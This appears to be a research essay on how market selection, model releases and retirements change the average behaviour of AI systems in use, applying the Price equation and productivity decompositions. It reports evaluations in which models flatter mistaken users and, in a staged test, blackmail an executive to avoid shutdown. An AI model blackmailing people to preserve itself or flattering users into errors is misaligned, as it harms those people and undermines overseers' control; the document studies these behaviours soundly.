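There is less pressure on models to be alike in how they respond when a user insists on a mistake or asks for something risky. Developers shape these responses mainly in later stages of training, through the examples they write, the answers they reward and the rules they adopt. Even when two companies' models can both identify a user's mistake, one company may want its model to correct the user at once, while the other may prefer it to be tactful.

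Two models' error rates can also be highly correlated while their averages differ widely. Suppose model A agrees with mistaken users in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of cases on four topics, and model B does so in 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Their rates are perfectly correlated across topics, but B's average is 40 percentage points higher, so moving users from A to B would raise the market average substantially. If two models had the same average rate but agreed with mistaken users on entirely different topics, their correlation could be low, and selection between them would leave the market average unchanged. The studies of shared errors therefore don't establish how much selection can change a market's average conduct.

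Tests that compare the behavior of different companies' models are more useful here. In 2025, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, tested 12 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on scenarios in which two values conflict, such as fairness and profit. The models' responses differed significantly in more than 70,000 of these scenarios. The researchers were looking for hard cases, so the result shows that the companies' models resolve some conflicts differently, but not how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

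How much models differ in flattery depends on the test. *SycEval* (2025), by Fanous and colleagues, challenged models' answers to questions in mathematics and medicine. Gemini gave in to the user in 62% of cases and ChatGPT in 57%, with Claude between them. *BrokenMath* (2025), by Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, gave models false versions of mathematical statements and asked for proofs. GPT-5 went along with the false statement in 29% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70%. All 11 models that Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested flattered users more than people do, so models differ in how strongly they show a shared tendency.

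Harmful behaviour can also vary widely between models. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an AI agent at a fictional company learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the original scenario, and in an adapted version they attempted blackmail in 9% and 1% of runs. The scenario was designed to leave the agent few alternatives, so the rates are not estimates of how often blackmail would occur in real use.

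Developers have since replaced all of these models, so a buyer in December 2026 would need new measurements. The tests still show that models on sale at about the same time can behave very differently.

### Variety within one model

Each model also runs in many configurations, which may differ more than the models themselves do. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, agents that all ran on one model became far more accurate when only their system prompts changed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably makes a model's open-ended answers more varied.

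The total variance of a trait is the variance between models plus the average variance within them. Suppose two models have equal market shares and agree with mistaken users at average rates of 0.25 and 0.35. The variance between them is 0.0025. Suppose also that half of each model's use runs under a strict prompt that lowers its rate by 0.15, and half under a warm prompt that raises it by 0.15. The variance within each model is then 0.0225, nine times the variance between them. An auditor who tested each model only with a standard prompt would miss 90% of the variation that selection could act on.

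No one knows how many configurations are in use, because most operators keep their system prompts private. The number must be large, since EconoTimes reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous year, and a single customer may run dozens of prompts. Many of these prompts will differ only in ways that don't affect conduct, such as the name of the company, so the number of configurations that differ in a given trait is probably much smaller than the number of prompts.

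Selection among configurations also depends on different people than selection among models does. A user who dislikes one shop's assistant may go to another shop, even if both assistants run on the same model. The first configuration then gets less use and the second gets more, but the model's share doesn't change.

### Models that the public cannot choose

Some models aren't available to ordinary customers. Momentic notes that Google released Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026 and announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October, but initially limited both to cybersecurity defenders and partners. Developers also keep some models only for their own staff.

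Internal models add to the existing variety, but public demand can't yet affect how widely they are used. Customers can't reward an internal model for being unusually honest or abandon it for being unusually deceptive. Its growth depends on decisions inside the company. A developer might give such a model a lot of research work, so it could already account for a significant share of all AI use measured by computing power, even though it has no share measured by number of users.

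The public can sometimes choose a model without knowing who made it. Space Bunny Alpha, listed on OpenRouter under the developer name "stealth", was the site's third most-used model over thirty days in the autumn, processing 46.9 trillion tokens. Its users could judge its speed, price and answers, but not the traits that buyers normally infer from a maker's reputation.

### Wide and narrow traits

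How much a gap between two models matters in practice depends on how much use shifts from one to the other. In the year to October 2026, ChatGPT's share of chatbot visits fell by 16.5 percentage points, or about a sixth of the market. The table shows how much the average would change if a sixth of use moved between the two models named and neither model changed after testing.

| Trait | Lower model | Higher model | Gap (points) | Change in average (points) |
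|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in when a user disputes an answer | ChatGPT, 57% | Gemini, 62% | 6 | 1 |
| Blackmail in a staged test | DeepSeek-R1, 79% | Claude Opus 4, 96% | 17 | 3 |
| Trying to prove a false statement | GPT-5, 29% | DeepSeek-V3.1, 70% | 41 | 7 |
| Cooperating when most games last one round | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2% | GPT-4o mini, 96% | 94 | 16 |

The last row comes from Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. Each gap is between a particular pair of models, and several of these pairs were the extremes in their test, so two models chosen at random would usually differ by less.

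Models probably vary least on well-known facts and common misconceptions, because shared training data and common tests make their answers similar. Selection can still favour the more accurate models, but it will do little to remove a mistake that nearly all of them make. Open-ended writing may also vary little when everyone uses similar prompts, though the evidence is disputed and prompting can increase the variety.

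Models probably differ moderately in how much they flatter users in everyday conversation, and configurations probably differ more, since a system prompt can ask for warmth or bluntness. Models are likely to differ most in how they behave under pressure and how they choose between conflicting values. A change in market shares could therefore have a large effect on how AI systems respond to a user who is mistaken about Colombian law, but little effect on the mistakes the systems themselves make about it.

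## New releases compared with shifts among existing models

A critic could accept that selection works among exact copies but doubt that it matters much in practice. If developers replace their models every few months, most of the change in average behaviour may come from the new models, and shifts among the old ones may be too slow to add much. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-6.2 in November, and four other numbered versions in between, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a community table of release and shutdown dates.

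Testing that objection requires a way to divide the change in a market's average between new and existing models. Economists face the same problem when they try to explain why an industry has become more productive.

### How economists divide an industry's growth

An industry's average productivity can rise because existing factories improve, because better factories grow at the expense of worse ones, because good new factories open, or because bad old ones close. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, use a formula that separates these causes. In the notation of the Price equation, with z̄ as the average at the start, it is

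Δz̄ = Σ_C sᵢΔzᵢ + Σ_C (zᵢ − z̄)Δsᵢ + Σ_C ΔzᵢΔsᵢ + Σ_N s′ᵢ(z′ᵢ − z̄) − Σ_X sᵢ(zᵢ − z̄)

C stands for factories that continue, N for new ones and X for those that close. The first sum is the "within" part, which holds the shares fixed and counts improvement inside factories. The second is the "between" part, which holds productivity fixed and counts changes in share. The third, the "cross" part, is positive if the factories that improve also grow. The last two sums measure the effects of entry and exit. A new factory raises the average only if it is more productive than the industry was at the start.

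Foster and colleagues applied the formula to American manufacturing from 1977 to 1987, when output relative to labour, capital and materials combined rose by about 10%. They also tried a method that replaces the starting values with averages of the two years and has no separate cross part.

| Part of the growth | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Within factories | 48% | 65% |
| Between factories | −8% | 10% |
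| Cross | 34% | none |
| Entry and exit together | 26% | 25% |

Entry and exit account for about a quarter of the growth in both columns, but the contribution of shifts between continuing factories changes sign. The result also depends on how far apart the two dates are. New plants had 1% of employment when the researchers compared consecutive years and 26% when they compared years a decade apart.

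These percentages don't apply to AI models, because a factory can buy new machines and retrain its staff, but a model's weights stay fixed. With exact copying, the within and cross parts are zero. In the first method, those two parts made up 82% of manufacturing growth. Foster and colleagues also review theories that describe fixed AI models better than the manufacturing averages do. In these theories, only new factories can adopt new technology, so growth has to come from opening new factories and closing old ones.

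### A market with one retirement and one release

Suppose models A, B and C have 50%, 30% and 20% of use, and agree with mistaken users at rates of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. C's developer retires it, and a new model, D, with a rate of 0.05, takes 40% of use, which leaves A and B with 30% each. The average rate, weighted by use, falls from 0.19 to 0.11.

The first method divides this change as follows:

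- Entry of D: 0.4 × (0.05 − 0.19) = −0.056
- Retirement of C: −0.2 × (0.40 − 0.19) = −0.042
- Shifts among survivors: (0.10 − 0.19) × (−0.2) + (0.20 − 0.19) × 0 = +0.018

The release and the retirement lowered the average rate of flattery, while the shift between A and B raised it, because A had a below-average rate and lost use. The total change alone does not show that selection among the surviving models favoured the more flattering one.

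The size of that last part depends on the method. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025), a study of Indonesian firms, describes a newer version by Melitz and Polanec, which compares new and departing firms with the survivors instead of with the whole industry.

| Part of the change | First method | Second method | Melitz and Polanec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry of D | −0.056 | −0.040 | −0.0400 |
| Retirement of C | −0.042 | −0.050 | −0.0525 |
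| Shifts between A and B | +0.018 | +0.010 | +0.0125 |
| Total | −0.080 | −0.080 | −0.0800 |

Melitz and Polanec's newer version is the best of the three for studying selection among survivors. Suppose D had taken its customers from A and B in proportion to their size, so that A stayed five thirds as large as B. Selection between A and B would then have had no effect, and Melitz and Polanec's method gives zero. The first method gives +0.0105 because it treats A's loss of share to D as a shift among survivors.

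### Adding arrivals to the Price equation

The between and within parts closely match the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation. But in the standard equation, every later individual descends from an earlier one, and a model that a new company trains from scratch has no obvious ancestor in the market.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, removed that restriction. Their equation allows any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants, and the Price equation is a special case of it. It therefore covers migration, in which individuals arrive from outside the population. In a simple case where each later model has one parent or none, one extra term is enough:

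Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄ + m(z_N − z_D)

Here m is the arrivals' share of use at the end, z_N is their average trait, and z_D is the average trait of everything that descends from the original models.

A retired model has a growth factor of zero, so its retirement belongs in the selection term. In the example, A and B end with equal use and an average rate of 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the original three models, so the selection term is −0.040. The arrival term is 0.4 × (0.05 − 0.15), also −0.040, so each term accounts for half of the fall. The selection term equals the sum of the retirement and survivor parts in Melitz and Polanec's method.

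That even split depends on D having no parent. If C's developer built D to succeed C and moved C's customers to it, D's use descends from C's. The share of C's line then rose from 20% to 40%, while its rate fell by 0.35. The selection term becomes +0.060, the transmission term becomes −0.140, and the arrival term disappears. With the same market figures, selection therefore raises the average if D descends from C but lowers it if D has no parent. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's equation can also represent a model with several parents, which D would have if, for example, its developer had retrained C's weights on A's outputs.

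Most retirements seem to follow the successor pattern. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public GitHub code for changes that moved software off models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. Of the 2,236 changes that named the new model, around 70% stayed with the company that had retired the old one, 16% added a second company's model alongside the first company's, and only 8% switched to another company. Developers also rarely compared the old and new models, since fewer than one in twenty of the messages describing the changes mentioned a test suite.

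Public code may not represent large businesses. Also, when two people checked a sample of the matches, they judged only 62% to be real moves away from a retired model, though the 8% figure was the same among the moves they confirmed. A customer who follows the developer's recommendation gets whatever traits the successor has.

### How often one measures

The split between arrival and selection also depends on the length of the period, as it did for the American factories. Suppose someone takes an extra measurement soon after D's release, when D has 5% of use, taken from A, B and C in proportion to their shares. By then the average has fallen by 0.007, from 0.19 to 0.183, which is the whole arrival term. D is now an existing model, so the remaining fall of 0.073, as D grows and C disappears, is all selection. The extra measurement reduces the arrival term from half of the total change to 9%,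 although the start and end points are the same.

New models often gain use so quickly that the length of the measurement interval affects whether the gain counts as arrival or selection. According to *State of AI*, the models of the Chinese company MiniMax went from no use on OpenRouter to substantial traffic within one quarter. *Demand for LLMs* found that use of a new model settles within weeks. Most of the use gained in a successful launch would therefore count as arrival in quarterly figures but as selection in daily ones. The exception is when a developer sends all its traffic to the new model on the first day, which counts as arrival at any time scale.

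The critic is right that D's release mattered, because without it the average could have reached 0.11 only if A had grown from 50% of the market to at least 90%. But D's effect on the average depended on how many customers chose it or followed C's developer to it, and with no users it would have had no effect.

### Time in service

Selection can act on existing models only until developers withdraw them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates for its models, whose names usually contain a date close to their release. Endoflife.date gives release and retirement dates for OpenAI's models, and Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* gives them for some of Google's. The table covers access for software developers, and dates after 5 December 2026 are scheduled.

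| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 | 32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, second version | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
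| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | March 2026 | August 2026 | 5 |

Models from 2025 mostly stay in service for 12 to 21 months, though some specialised versions are retired much sooner. New releases cause many of the retirements. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and Google Cloud's *Model versions* states that Google announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out.

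A model's period of heavy use can be shorter than its time in service. In *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), two DeepSeek models dominated traffic in the early months, and newer models such as Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 became prominent later in the same year. Scientists' use of models has also become shorter-lived. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) traced 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. It defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stayed above half its peak, and found that lifespans were 23% shorter with each later year of release.

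The takeover formula gives the share a model can reach in 15 months, or five quarters, if it keeps a steady advantage over the rest of the market.

| Advantage per quarter | Starting from 1% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1% | 22% | 52% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 29% | 62% |
| 50% | 7% | 65% | 88% |
| 100% | 24% | 89% | 97% |

A rare model with a modest advantage will hardly affect the average before its developer retires it. A model would have to grow about two and a half times as fast as everything else to go from 1% of the market to half in five quarters. A model that is already common can matter much more. If a model with a 10% advantage starts at 20% of the market and agrees with mistaken users 40 percentage points more often than the rest, it raises the average rate of such agreement by about 3.5 points in its lifetime. Advantages can also be very large where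 switching is easy, as the weekly swings on OpenRouter show.

The objection is therefore strong for small advantages and rare types, but much weaker for large differences among leading models. Selection would matter more if new models were released less often. If models stayed in service for three years, the model that started at 20% with a 10% advantage would reach 44% instead of 29%. But if no new models were released at all, selection would eventually have no differences left to act on.

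Developers' retirement schedules don't apply to models that people download and run on their own machines. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) counted models on servers that run the program Ollama and are open to the internet. From July 2025, the most common model each month was the tiny smollm2:135m, and thousands of less common ones remained visible. The counts may include models that nobody uses.

### How past selection affects later releases

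Selection among today's models may also influence what developers build next. If so, part of selection's effect will appear in the transmission or arrival term, and a small selection term will understate its importance.

A company whose models gain customers can usually afford more computing power and researchers for its next model. Expected sales can also motivate development. Foster and colleagues describe an economic theory by Aghion and Howitt in which companies pay for research because a successful innovation earns monopoly profits until the next one replaces it. *State of AI* found that open models whose development stagnates tend to lose share to those with frequent updates.

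Developers can also copy a rival's successful training recipe or distil its popular model. Foster and colleagues cite studies of manufacturing in which new technologies took several years to spread between firms, whereas an AI company can start collecting the outputs of a rival's model on the day it goes on sale. However, developers will mainly copy whatever they think made the model successful, and may leave out or correct its other traits.

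The third route is customer loyalty. Most software in Kim's study stayed with the same company after a model was retired, so a successor starts with many of its predecessor's users. A model's growth can therefore benefit the whole line, even if the model itself leaves service after 13 months. A line of models could gain share for many years if its advantage lasts from one model to the next.

How much of a trait survives this process depends on how closely successors resemble their predecessors. Suppose selection raises the average rate of agreeing with mistaken users by 0.02 in each generation of models, and new models keep a fraction h of the accumulated rise. If fresh designs also restore the variety that selection uses up, the rise approaches

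0.02 / (1 − h)

With h = 0, every generation starts from the same baseline and the rise never exceeds 0.02. The rise approaches 0.04 with h = 0.5 and 0.20 with h = 0.9. A developer that notices the trait and trains against it could make h negative. Exact copying doesn't affect h, which depends entirely on what developers do between one model and the next.

There is still little evidence for this influence. GPT-4o is a possible example. Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it is retiring the model partly because "these improvements are now in place" in its successors. If the improvements included the warmth that users had fought to keep, then their attachment to one fixed model also changed the design of later ones. Establishing that would require comparing the models' behaviour and examining OpenAI's reasons.

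### Measurements needed to make the split

No published study appears to have divided a change in AI behaviour into selection, retirement and new releases. The closest work, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), compares two ways of measuring the price of AI text and code between January 2025 and July 2026. Tracking each model's own price showed a fall of 7% a year, while adjusting for the models' capability showed a fall of about 40% a year, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%. The difference came from new models, which offered more capability at similar prices. In the three months with the largest falls, models already on sale moved the price index by no more than about 0.2%.

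This supports the critic's position on price and capability. But it provides little evidence about the effect of selection, because Zhu's main index counts every listing equally and so does not change when customers move from one model to another. Capability is also the trait that developers work hardest to improve with each release. Flattery or caution may not change as steadily in one direction, in which case shifts in use could account for more of the total change.

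A trait weighted by use would be a better starting point. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, a German post by asator, quotes a journal article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, which found that the median intelligence score of models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. With each model's score and monthly share, researchers could divide a similar rise in the mean into its parts, but the formulas don't work for medians.

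Doing the same for behaviour would take three kinds of data:

1. The use of every model version, at least monthly and by a single measure, with the dates of its release and retirement. Operators would ideally report separate figures for each configuration.
2. Each version's score on the same test of behaviour, in the configuration that people actually use.
3. A record of what each new model came from, and of where the customers of each retired model went.

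Demirer and colleagues have analysed usage records of the first kind from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service. Records of the third kind are scarcer. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old and new versions of open models in use side by side, but cautions that a single snapshot can't establish how customers move between them. Tracking that movement would require records that follow groups of customers from one release to the next.

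Outsiders usually can't run a closed model after its developer withdraws it. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 for software developers on 11 December 2026, so researchers who want to include either model in such a study should test its behaviour before then.
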